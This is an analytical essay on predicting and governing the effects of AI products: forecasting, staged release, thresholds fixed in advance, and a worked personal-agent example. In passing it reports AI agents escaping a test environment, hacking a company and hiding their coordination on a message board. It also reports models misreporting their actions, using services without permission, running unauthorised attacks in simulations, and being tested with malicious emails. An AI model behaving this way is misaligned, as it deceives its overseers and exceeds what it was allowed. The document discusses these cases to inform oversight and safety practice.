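People would lose more if the chatbot were never built than if it were briefly delayed, unless someone else provided something as good. A company should therefore not defend a hurried launch by listing everything people would lose if the product never existed. It should also count only benefits it has evidence for, or any product could seem too valuable to postpone. OpenAI had a reason of this kind to keep GG, because the gains in mathematics and coding were useful to many people. But it would have needed to compare those gains with the harm of continued flattery, and it has not published such a comparison.

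### Whether companies already imagine success

Some people might object that companies hardly need encouragement to imagine success, since they do it whenever they write a business plan. In early 2023, for example, OpenAI hired a company to measure how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, recalled colleagues asking why it mattered whether people used "the thing". By April 2025, the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure. That October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" because the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. One goal in the accompanying memo was to raise daily users by 5 per cent before the end of the year.

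OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement" and says that people return to ChatGPT because it is useful. That must often be true, but people also return to things they depend on, so the company can't tell from the number of visits alone whether the product is helpful or a harmful habit. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe people who came back daily for many hours, with devastating results, and whose visits would have improved the company's figures.

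Product teams don't need more optimism, as the objection says. People writing a success scenario should start from the company's forecast and ask what else would be true if it came true. If OpenAI gets its 5 per cent, for example, they should ask which activities the new daily users have given up and whether those users would be glad of the change a year later, since the company can make its forecast without answering either question.

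### Whether looking for benefits turns critics into promoters

Another worry is that an ethicist who has to find benefits will end up selling the product. She may hope to please the people who pay her, and the company can quote her praise in an advertisement. This worry would have been reasonable about Axon's board. The company offered each member $5,000 a year and another $5,000 for each of two annual meetings, and most of the civil liberties and racial justice advocates it invited refused to join.

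The board strongly supported software that hides people's faces in body camera footage, because the cost of doing this by hand can keep police departments from releasing the footage to the public. It also suggested, without being asked, that Axon make products to help the public hold the police to account. Yet in the same report it told Axon not to put face recognition on its cameras, and most of the members who were still serving in 2022 resigned over the armed drone. Looking for benefits didn't stop the members from objecting, and it may have made their objections harder to dismiss, since Axon could not say that they opposed all police technology.

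The board also assessed benefits critically. It asked for evidence that the problem existed, compared the product with what people already did, and was willing to stop when it found no meaningful benefit. An ethicist who examined the companion chatbot this way might reach a conclusion that few marketing departments would want to publish, such as that it helps housebound people but offers most students nothing they couldn't get from a friend.

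An ethicist who has to invent a product's benefits as well as judge them is more likely to overrate them, because people tend to grow fond of their own ideas. A company could instead have the product team write down the benefits it expects and ask the ethicist to test those claims. If she proposes a use of her own, somebody else should assess it. She should also be free to publish her conclusions, because a company that can quote her favourable findings and suppress the others can use her to promote the product whether or not she agrees.

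## How far the effects of a product can be predicted

Failure scenarios and success scenarios both describe the future. If the team behind the companion chatbot writes that heavy users will lose touch with their friends, a manager can reasonably ask how anyone knows. Scholars earlier debated this kind of prediction over nuclear power and nanotechnology, and forecasting contests now give some evidence of how well people and AI systems predict.

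### The Collingridge dilemma

The British researcher David Collingridge wrote in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but don't yet know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. Once they do know, control is "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

Controlling a technology becomes expensive because people arrange their lives and businesses around it. Collingridge called this entrenchment. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, adds that groups with an interest in keeping the technology form and obstruct change. Even software can become entrenched. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users protested that the company restored the old model for paying customers within days.

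Forecasts can make entrenchment worse. Collingridge gave the example of energy planners who assume, to be safe, that demand will grow quickly. They build large power stations, consumers get used to plentiful electricity, and demand grows. The forecast looks accurate, but it came true because the planners acted on it. Similarly, if charities expected lonely people to turn to chatbots and closed their telephone befriending services, more lonely people would turn to chatbots.

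Collingridge wanted planners to prefer technologies whose mistakes are quick to discover and cheap to correct, and to keep alternatives available, rather than try to predict better. Genus and Stirling find that people who cite the dilemma often neglect this part of his work. Genus and Stirling also criticise him for not explaining how to decide who counts as affected by a technology, or how those people would get a say.

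The Collingridge dilemma describes only a tendency, and developers usually know something about a product's effects early on. Collingridge thought that experience with similar decisions could help people avoid big mistakes. For example, a company planning a companion chatbot today can study what happened to Replika's users before its own product has any.

### Nordmann's "if and then"

Early warnings can also be overstated. In *If and Then*, the philosopher Nordmann (2007) criticised a habit he found in debates about nanotechnology and human enhancement. Someone begins with a development that is merely possible ("if we could do this"), then treats it as a fact by moving to a consequence that demands attention now ("then we must prepare").

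One of his examples is life extension. If scientists could make people immortal, it would be fair to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. But some enthusiasts suggested that anyone who objects to the research today is complicit in murder, however unlikely the research is to succeed.

Nordmann had three complaints about this. It relies on people's credulity. It wastes ethical concern, which he considered a scarce resource, on remote futures while present technologies need attention. And it requires people to judge a world in which humans have changed so much that nobody knows which values to judge it by. He contrasted it with the debate about global warming, in which people first checked that the trend was real and then looked for ways to stop it.

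One of Nordmann's examples, a prediction about brain–computer interfaces, can now be checked. The minutes of a workshop noted that paralysed patients could communicate 40 bits a minute, up from 2 in 2002, and suggested that at this rate of improvement they might reach the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann saw no existing trend leading to that speed. Patients did not reach it by 2020, but in 2023 two American research groups turned paralysed patients' attempts to speak into text at 62 and 78 words a minute. The faster rate is about half the speed of ordinary conversation.

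The other example was AI. Nick Bostrom had written that anyone who imagined 2050 without human-level AI was making a big assumption that might be false. Nordmann objected that Bostrom was asking people to consider the consequences of something "incredible". But calling a future incredible is also a forecast, and now that AI systems solve important open problems in mathematics, Nordmann's looks much less justified than Bostrom's caution.

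He is still right to demand evidence for the "if". But likelihood can't be the only test, because a small chance of severe harm may deserve more attention than a large chance of trivial harm. If a team thought there was a 2 per cent chance that its chatbot would drive many teenagers to harm themselves, it would be wrong to wait until the chance exceeded 50 per cent before acting.

### Lazar's case for anticipatory ethics

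Seth Lazar's essay *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, defends anticipatory ethics, which means identifying a technology's ethical problems before it is in use, in order to shape it. Lazar accepts that much talk about the future is bad and argues that ethicists should do it better.

He first sets out the objections, some of which are moral. An ethicist who discusses the effects of very powerful AI seems to endorse the claims of the people selling it. Ethicists who want to avoid that impression may predict catastrophe instead, which draws attention away from present harms and leaves out the more likely futures in which humanity survives but society changes permanently.

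Another objection is that ethicists may slip into technological determinism, the belief that a technology's properties determine what it will do to society. Early critics of the internet reasoned that personalised feeds could trap people in "filter bubbles" of agreeable opinion, and concluded that they would. Others feared that targeted advertising would let companies control people, although research found that its effects were modest at most. People are also bad at predicting complex social events, and futurists rarely check their old predictions.

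Lazar replies that designers can't avoid anticipation. If a product may do serious harm before anyone can repair it, they have to reduce the risk in advance, and they can only do that by relying on some expectation of what the product will do. He thinks anticipation is especially important under four conditions:

1. The technology is advancing rapidly.
2. The gap between a discovery and its use across society could be small.
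3. The possible outcomes differ greatly in how good or bad they are.
4. People have ways to influence the outcome in advance.

For the first condition, Lazar pointed to reasoning models, which can use more computation on hard problems and backtrack from a mistaken line of reasoning. He thought these abilities weakened two obstacles to progress, but he did not claim that progress would be unlimited. Events since April 2025 have supported his view.

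The third condition is harder to apply than it looks, because a wide range of imagined outcomes may only reflect how little anyone knows. Lazar mentions economic growth ten times as fast as today's, the transformation of work, and computer networks that nobody can defend. A team should have some reason to think that both the good and the bad extremes could happen.

On the fourth, Lazar observes that ethicists can advise on whether to permit cloning but can't adjust how it works, whereas developers can build values into an AI system. This is true of chatbots, because their manner depends heavily on the reward signals the product team chooses. But an ethicist outside the team may have no more influence over those signals than over how cloning works.

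### Whether society changes as fast as AI does

The second condition is the most disputed. Lazar argues that every part of society depends on computer systems run by companies that conduct or finance advanced AI research, so a new model can reach billions of people through a software update. Google's founders took about five years to bring their doctoral research on ranking web pages to hundreds of millions of people. By 2010, Facebook could turn a conference paper on predicting clicks into a product with 700 million users within months.

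The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published nine days before Lazar's essay. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world, rather than to a separate, superintelligent species. In slides with the same title, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades". In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain that by "normal" they do not mean mundane or predictable.

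They have kept this view through a year of rapid progress. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) calls advanced AI transformative but argues that the speed at which people and organisations change will limit its effects more than its own abilities will. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) adds that the framework holds unless there is some discontinuity, such as AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves.

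Radiology shows how hard it can be to predict a product's effects. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously outperform them. According to Prospect, the Mayo Clinic in the United States now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55 per cent more radiologists than it did in 2016. Hinton has withdrawn the prediction. He understood the technology, but its effect on jobs also depended on the other work radiologists do and how hospitals operate.

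If a product's effects usually take decades to appear, ethicists have more time to observe and correct them, and the Collingridge dilemma is less severe. But the delay depends on who has to change. A hospital has to retrain staff, satisfy regulators and decide who is liable for mistakes, while a lonely person can start confiding in a chatbot immediately. OpenAI's update that made its chatbot more flattering reached hundreds of millions of users in two days. Lazar's second condition therefore holds for consumer chatbots even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about most of the economy.

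### The technological horizon

Lazar answers the objections about knowledge by limiting what ethicists should try to foresee. He sets the limit at the "technological horizon", meaning the futures that people can reasonably understand from present technology and institutions. Within it, an ethicist considers plausible extensions of today's AI and assumes that society stays roughly as it is. If both could change without limit, there would be too many possibilities to discuss, and nobody could influence a purely imaginary system.

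Lazar also recommends making conditional projections instead of forecasting which capabilities will exist or how the world will turn out overall. A conditional projection describes what would follow if a given capability existed in a given setting. For example, AI agents that use a computer on someone's behalf might remain unreliable for years, become as good as a competent person, or become much better. Without knowing which will happen, an ethicist can still see that large technology companies would probably gain more power if they ran capable agents. This is one hazard, and other forces might offset it.

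The team can make the same kind of projection for the companion chatbot. If the chatbot remembered years of conversations, and the company earned more the longer people talked, the company would have a reason to let it replace users' friends. A flat monthly price would weaken that reason. The team can act on this projection without predicting how many friendships will end.

This is an improvement, but it still relies on prediction. The "then" part contains a claim about how people will behave, and such claims can be wrong even when the technology is familiar. The filter bubble warning, for example, concerned existing software in an existing society, well within the horizon. Lazar could reply that the mistake was to predict the overall outcome, and that the warning should have been limited to the claim that personalised feeds make it easier to avoid disagreement. That weaker claim is less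 likely to be wrong, but it is less useful to a product team, which needs to know roughly how large a harm is before it gives up revenue to prevent it.

A team also has to judge roughly how probable different conditions are when choosing which to study, because it could list thousands of plausible ones and has time to examine perhaps twenty.

Lazar answers the moral objection about hype by saying that conditional projections can't plausibly add to it. Nordmann's examples suggest they can, since they all began as conditionals, and a company's marketing department can drop an "if" as easily as an enthusiast can. Lazar is more convincing on the objection about attention. Whether concern about future harm reduces concern about present harm is an empirical question, and the future harm may be more serious. Ethicists can also choose to study futures that are neither normal nor catastrophic.

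### Whether transformative AI is within the horizon

Lazar argues that transformative AI may lie within the horizon, though it seems an obvious example of something beyond it. He defines transformative AI as AI that rapidly and radically changes nearly every part of society, and whose abilities are hard to anticipate in detail. He compares predicting its effects to predicting what would happen if a genie granted unlimited wishes. Waiting for better evidence might be wiser, but he gives four reasons for his view.

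1. There is a non-trivial chance that someone will build it within ten years.
2. It will probably resemble existing AI in its basic design, at least as much as the 2025 model DeepSeek R1 resembles GPT-2, from 2019.
3. The society into which it arrives will be broadly like the present one.
4. Today's leading companies will probably build it, so people can influence it now.

The first and fourth reasons look stronger in late 2026 than they did when he wrote, but the second doesn't fully support his conclusion. GPT-2 and R1 do have similar designs, but GPT-2 could barely stay on topic for a page, while R1 could solve difficult mathematical problems. Someone who understood GPT-2 perfectly in 2019 would not have known from its design that millions of people would later ask its successors for health advice.

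The third reason conflicts with the definition. If transformative AI changes nearly every part of society, present institutions can help us predict its arrival and perhaps its first effects, but not life ten years later. Lazar recognises this problem and says that a theory of such a world should explain, one change at a time, how the present would turn into it. This is a more disciplined approach than describing the final result.

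He also offers two approaches that need much less foresight. The first is to examine a company's own vision of the future. If a company says it is building a safe superintelligence but has not considered how a democracy would control it, the plan is flawed whether or not the company succeeds. The second is to ask which current theories would stop working. Much political philosophy assumes that people have roughly equal abilities and depend on one another, and it would need revision if software with a moral claim to be treated as a person could copy itself or merge with others.

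An in-house ethicist could use the first approach now, because a business plan already contains a vision of the future. Lazar acknowledges that reasonable experts disagree about where the horizon is. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this kind of criticism but reject his estimate of how soon society will change.

### Véliz on prediction and power

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks people should trust predictions much less. In *Prophecy* (Véliz and Green, 2026), a podcast about her book of the same name, she calls most public predictions "power plays in disguise". An executive who says that everyone will soon use AI for everything wants listeners to buy AI and so make the prediction true, even though the claim sounds like a description of the world.

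Some predictions also create their own evidence. Suppose many employers use similar software to screen job applicants, and it rates one person as unemployable. Nobody hires him, and the software's maker can cite his unemployment as proof that the software is accurate. Véliz would therefore restrict predictions about individuals, but she accepts predictions about populations, for example in public health. She recommends that companies prepare for uncertainty instead of trying to predict the future.

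Véliz's argument is a good reason to be suspicious of a company's sales forecast, but it doesn't show that the forecast is false, because people with selfish motives are sometimes right. Preparing also requires choosing what to prepare for, which depends on some view of what might happen. Véliz makes predictions herself, saying that AI much smarter than people is very far away shortly before she says that experts are no better than anyone else at predicting where their field is going.

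### Why warnings are hard to score

Predictions like an executive's can fulfil themselves, but a warning can lead people to prevent the harm it predicts. The person giving the warning usually hopes for this, even though the warning then looks mistaken.

| | Nobody acts on the warning | People act on the warning |
|---|---|---|
| The danger was real | The harm appears | The harm may not appear |
| The danger was not real | No harm appears | No harm appears |

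If a warning is followed by no harm, that is weaker evidence against the warning when the precautions people took were likely to work. Suppose a warning has a 50 per cent chance of being right, and the harm it predicts would then certainly happen unless someone acted. If people take precautions that would prevent a real harm 80 per cent of the time, and no harm appears, the chance that the warning was right falls only to 44 per cent. If the precautions would work only 10 per cent of the time, it falls to 9 per cent.

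Discriminatory algorithms are Lazar's main example of a warning that people heeded. He says they have done less harm than readers of the research might have feared, and credits the researchers who exposed the danger, proposed remedies and opposed the use of systems that nobody could fix. He mentions a Google program that labelled photographs in a racist way, early search results for "black girls", and face recognition that was less accurate for some groups. In each case, researchers or users found the problem and the companies made changes.

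All three products were already in use, so this was early detection more than foresight, as Lazar partly concedes. Nobody knows how much harm the researchers prevented, and existing laws against discrimination may also have made companies careful. The size of the remaining harm is unknown too, since applicants rejected by software seldom learn why. But the researchers were right about how the harm would arise. They said that careless use of historical data would produce biased systems, and they could test that on systems nobody had corrected. Véliz describes a recruitment tool at Amazon that learned from ten years of mostly male hiring and marked down applications that mentioned a women's team.

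The staged release of GPT-2 is a less clear case. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the model but withheld the full version, citing the risk that people would use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others or send spam. It published larger and larger versions over nine months. When it released the full model in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics could say that the fear was exaggerated, and defenders that the delay gave people time to prepare. Two Brown University graduates published their own version of the full model in August and no wave of fake news followed, which slightly weakens the defence. GPT-2 was probably not very dangerous, although OpenAI could not have been sure of that in February.

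Fears about the 2024 elections were less accurate. Lazar says some people concluded too soon that AI-generated content would destroy democratic institutions by itself, which did not happen. Twenty technology companies agreed in February 2024 to combat deceptive election content. The same month, after a fake call in President Biden's voice told New Hampshire voters to stay at home, the US communications regulator ruled that unsolicited calls with AI-generated voices were illegal. But anyone could still obtain software to make fake images and voices, so these precautions were probably too weak to have prevented a disaster. The fact that no disaster happened is therefore fairly good evidence against the extreme warning. A more modest warning, that AI would make some election fraud cheaper, was correct.

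Critics can make their warnings easier to judge by writing down how the harm would arise, how large it would be, by when it would occur, and what would prevent it. If the chatbot's ethicist predicts that unlimited evening use will reduce visits from relatives, the company could limit evening use for a randomly chosen half of a group of volunteers, leave it unlimited for the rest, and compare how often relatives visit each half.

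### The record of forecasts in late 2026

People predict some things well. According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains*, researchers examined about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms. The forecasts were well calibrated overall, meaning events given a 70 per cent chance, for instance, happened about 70 per cent of the time. But in some highly consequential areas, forecasters systematically gave probabilities that were too high or too low.

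AI systems have nearly caught up with the best human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters from the platform Metaculus with a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs, or bots. The table shows the bot team's average score per question against the professionals, where zero means equal performance.

| Round | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
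| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the latest one about 93 per cent of the time. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. The result also depends on which bots are on the team, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

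Other comparisons have produced similar results. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that leading models were about level with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) changed his mind, having written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. He works with a company that makes AI forecasters, so he may have an interest in this conclusion, but public results also support it. In August, bots held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines.

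Forecasts of AI progress have been less steady. The AI Futures Project publishes dates for milestones in AI research and explains its revisions:

- In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that Kokotajlo's middle estimate for AI that could replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.
- In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, said their dates had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident.
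- In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

The main reason for the November change was an estimate by METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had multiplied the pace by 1.7. In August, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of this by November was less than 4 per cent. They deserve credit for publishing testable forecasts and examining what went wrong. But if specialists with detailed data can be that surprised within three months, a product team should not rely on a plan that assumes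 a particular speed of progress. These forecasts are also about AI's capabilities, which are easier to measure than its effects on people.

### From short questions to social effects

A typical question in the Metaculus spring round was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026, and the answer was public within months. Whether companion chatbots will make people lonelier is harder to settle. Researchers would have to agree on how to measure loneliness, wait for years, and separate the effect of chatbots from everything else that changed in the meantime. Forecasters improve by learning quickly and often that they were wrong, but they might never find out whether a prediction about loneliness was wrong.

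Forecasters also draw on how often similar things have happened before. They can use many quarters of reported deliveries to forecast Tesla's next quarter, but they have no such record for the effects of living for twenty years with chatbots that remember every conversation, because no society has done so yet. Good calibration isn't enough to make a forecast useful. If one product in ten causes serious social harm, a forecaster who gives every product a 10 per cent chance of causing it is perfectly calibrated but can't tell a company which one to hold back.

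Contest organisers also choose the questions, and they pick ones they can settle. Much of an ethicist's contribution comes before any forecast, when she notices that nobody has asked whether the widower still sees his daughter. The contests don't test this skill, so a bot that forecasts as well as a professional may be no better than the product team at noticing a missing question.

Still, a team can break a large social question into smaller ones that forecasters can answer. Before a trial of the companion chatbot, it could ask what share of users will still talk to it daily after three months, how many evenings a month users will spend with other people, compared with a control group, and how many will say they want to stop but can't. People and bots could both submit probabilities, and the trial would show whose were more accurate. OpenAI already does something similar when it replays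 old conversations to predict a new model's faults, but it counts bad answers, which are much easier to observe than changes in users' lives.

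## Deciding on a release when forecasts are unreliable

A company has to decide whether to release its companion chatbot even though nobody can predict how many friendships it will end. The company can rely less on forecasts by following rules that limit the damage when a forecast is wrong. It can release the chatbot in stages, decide in advance which results would halt the release, prefer choices it can undo, and write down its reasons whenever it overrules an objection.

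### Staged release

In a staged release, a company gives the product to a small group, checks the results, and then gives it to a larger group. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019 and now does something similar with its own staff. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's tests and safeguards, the company restricted use of its Astra models at first, before making them widely available to employees as coding agents.

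A staged release works well for faults that appear quickly and are easy to recognise. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice about medicines to 1 user in 1,000 each week, about ten people in a first group of 10,000 will receive it each week, and the company can fix the fault before millions of people encounter it.

A staged release works badly for slow harm. If the company starts with 10,000 users and multiplies the number by ten every two weeks, it will have 10 million after six weeks. If people take six months to lose touch with their friends, everyone will have the chatbot long before the company sees the first case. Effects that depend on nearly everyone using a product, such as the closure of a bereavement group, won't appear in an early stage, however long it lasts.

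Early users may also differ from later ones. OpenAI launched its personal agents, called Dots, on its more expensive plans in September 2026 and opened them to people paying $20 a month in December, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). People on expensive plans can probably afford a mistaken purchase more easily, so their experience may understate the harm to everyone else.

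### Thresholds fixed in advance

A company can also set a threshold for stopping a launch before it has any results, like the "kill criterion" in a premortem. A manager who sees a bad figure a week before the launch can usually find a reason to accept it, but will find this harder after agreeing in writing that such a figure would stop the launch.

This rule works only for harms that somebody measures. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents had worked together for months beforehand, leaving each other notes on a message board that OpenAI didn't know about. OpenAI had closely monitored only its "highest risk workloads". A threshold for secret communication between agents would have been useless because nobody was monitoring the message board.

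A company may also stop treating a harm as a reason to hold back a model. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks covered by its Preparedness Framework and said it would handle persuasion through other policies. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that this was a mistake, given how persuasive language models were becoming. Persuasion can do diffuse harm, since a model might slightly shift the opinions of millions of people without any of them complaining.

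Diffuse harm can also accumulate if a company compares each version only with the previous one. Suppose it blocks any update that increases users' dependence on the chatbot by more than 5 per cent. Ten updates that each increase dependence by 5 per cent would all pass, but together they would increase it by 63 per cent. The company can prevent this by also comparing every update with a fixed starting point.

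### Choices that can be undone

Collingridge advised choosing technologies whose mistakes are easy to correct. A company can change or withdraw a chatbot that runs on its own computers, but it can't withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed its first open-weight model in years to do more safety tests. Aidan Clark, who led the research, said, "This one can't be deprecated", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). OpenAI released the model the following month.

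Some American politicians want to make part of this rule compulsory. A news report on Rep. Ted Lieu's website describes a bill that would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down, slow or suspend their models.

But withdrawing a product doesn't reverse what it has already done. OpenAI could restore an older version of ChatGPT in a day, but that wouldn't repair a marriage someone had ended on the flattering version's advice. A company also has to notice a harm before it can respond, so being able to withdraw a product easily gives little protection against slow or diffuse effects. Delay can also cause irreversible harm, as when someone dies waiting for a medical product.

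### Written reasons for overruling an objection

Suppose an ethicist objects that the companion chatbot will replace visits from relatives, and the head of product launches it anyway. The head of product could record the objection in the ethicist's own words, the reason for rejecting it, and what evidence would justify a different decision. That evidence might be a 10 per cent fall in visits within six months. The ethicist can then come back with the figures, which is more useful than repeating the objection and less risky than going to the press.

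A record like this helps correct mistakes caused by haste or forgetfulness. It can't prevent harm that becomes permanent before the review date, and it covers only objections that somebody raised. OpenAI already requires written reasons when it accepts a remaining risk of catastrophe. Extending the practice to ordinary objections would take very little work.

### Acting early or waiting for evidence

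These rules don't specify how much evidence should be enough to hold a product back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, because AI changes faster than researchers can gather evidence about its risks. A government that acts early may adopt ineffective or harmful measures, while one that waits may leave people unprotected.

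People who favour waiting can point to warnings that turned out to be exaggerated, such as some about the 2024 elections. Rules against the wrong danger cost money, and governments seldom repeal them quickly.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a high standard of proof is less neutral than it sounds.

1. AI companies control much of the information about their products, and researchers find familiar, measurable harms easier to study than new or diffuse ones.
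2. A lack of evidence for a new or diffuse harm is therefore only weak evidence that the harm doesn't exist.
3. If governments act only on strong evidence, they will tend to neglect such harms even when they are serious.

Casper and colleagues compare this with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which delayed regulation by demanding more proof. They want governments to begin with rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to register models, admit independent assessors, report incidents and protect whistleblowers.

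The first premise fits the cases at OpenAI, where the company had data on heavy users that outsiders mostly lacked. The historical comparison is weaker, because it leaves out technologies that people feared for no good reason. But the recommendation doesn't depend on the comparison, because anyone who wants to wait for evidence should also want somebody to collect it.

In March 2025, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who served on Axon's board, accused OpenAI of rewriting the history of GPT-2's release. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports his complaint that a new OpenAI post favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Harms that develop slowly would almost never meet that standard.

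The value of waiting depends on what a company would learn in the meantime. Suppose a product has a 10 per cent chance of being seriously harmful. The company scores that harm at −100 and the benefit of a harmless product at +20. A three-month trial would postpone benefits worth 2, and the company would cancel the product if the trial revealed the harm.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Launch now | 8 |
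| Run a trial that would detect the harm 80% of the time | 14 |
| Run a trial that would detect the harm 10% of the time | 7 |

The trial is well worth running if it would probably reveal the harm. If the harm takes years to appear, the same trial is slightly worse than launching immediately, and the company needs a longer trial or a product it can easily withdraw. Severe, irreversible harm is a reason to act early. If the harm scored −300, launching would have a negative expected value with or without the weak trial, so the company should hold the product back until it has better evidence.

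### OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. The Wall Street Journal had reported the decision earlier that day. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model was too deceptive and went beyond what people had asked it to do without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that the model misled people about which actions it had taken and used outside services without permission.

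The model had improved in other respects. Sunil (2026), in *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety concerns*, quotes Jain on the difficulty of keeping a model within its instructions while "avoiding laziness" when it meets an obstacle. But Kanchwala reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that the new model had done worse than its predecessor on tests of both faults.

OpenAI therefore held back an important product just before its annual developer conference because of test results. This is good evidence that safety tests can stop a release at OpenAI. It is less clear whether the company applied a threshold set in advance or made a judgement at the time, since neither Sunil nor Gangwar reports what score the model needed.

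The decision also left the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, on sale. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, points out that the UK's AI Security Institute published worrying results for GPT-6 Astra on the same day. In simulations, the model had carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models and had created fake identities to deceive software developers. It often seemed to know that it was in a simulation, so nobody can be sure how it would behave outside one. A company that only checks whether a new model is worse than the old one may overlook faults in the old one.

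In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI found that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. This resembles one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI may have found the fault milder this time, but the result shows why outsiders would benefit from seeing the threshold for release as well as the decision.

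None of these accounts mentions an ethicist. One may have helped design the tests or argued for a strict standard, but there is no public evidence of it. Both faults concerned whether the model did what its users wanted, which engineers and customers care about too. The decision therefore doesn't show what OpenAI would do if a philosopher objected to a model that followed its instructions perfectly.

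### The outside auditors

Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) will form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. They made this commitment in a voluntary accord signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they know exactly what to check.

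Auditors could make all four release rules more credible. They could confirm, for instance, that a company had set its thresholds before the test, or that managers had written down why they overruled someone. But hiring auditors doesn't necessarily give a company's ethicists more influence. Unless the standards require it, an auditor has no reason to ask whether an ethicist objected to a product's purpose, or whether anyone listened.

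### A worked example: a personal agent

A personal agent carries out tasks for its user, often without waiting for instructions. OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse are examples. Each dot has its own computer and browser in the cloud, handles recurring jobs and follows up by text message and email. Suppose a company is about to release a similar agent that can send email and make purchases. All the figures for this imaginary product are assumptions:

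- It has 10 million users.
- It makes 20 purchases a month for each user, at an average of $40, and gets 0.1 per cent of them wrong.
- It sends 100 emails a month for each user, and 1 in 100,000 reveals something private to the wrong person.
- It saves each user three hours a month.

With these figures, the agent makes 200,000 wrong purchases a month, worth $8 million, and 10,000 private disclosures. It also saves 30 million hours.

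#### If the agent fails

A father asks the agent to arrange his daughter's stay at a clinic for eating disorders. A week later he tells it to move his meetings. The agent emails eleven colleagues to explain his absence and names the clinic. That month it also orders a second printer, which he doesn't notice until the bill arrives.

OpenAI tested Dots for mistakes of this general kind by giving them a series of tasks with different limits. It flagged 8.6 per cent of samples for exceeding the limits when five tasks came between the first and the last, and 19.7 per cent when ten did. None had severe consequences. The moderate violations included carrying information from one task to an unrelated one.

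In another test, OpenAI sent Dots 16,600 malicious emails over 100 runs, and none of the attacks succeeded. That is encouraging, but emails in the same run aren't independent trials. If the company counts only the 100 runs, attacks could still succeed in up to about 3 per cent of runs.

A gadfly might ask why the agent sends personal emails without showing them to the user first. They might also ask who decides that a purchase was wrong, who pays if the user never notices, and what the company owes the daughter, who didn't agree to use the product.

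To answer these questions, the company should choose 30,000 purchases at random and ask the users whether they wanted them. At the assumed error rate, it would expect about 30 errors, though the number would usually fall between 19 and 41 by chance. Satisfaction scores can't replace this check, because the average user gets one wrong purchase about every four years and most will rate the agent highly. Private disclosures are much rarer. Reviewers would have to read 300,000 emails for a 95 per cent chance of finding even one, so the company would need software to search for suspicious messages, with the users' permission, and people to check what it found.

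#### If the agent succeeds

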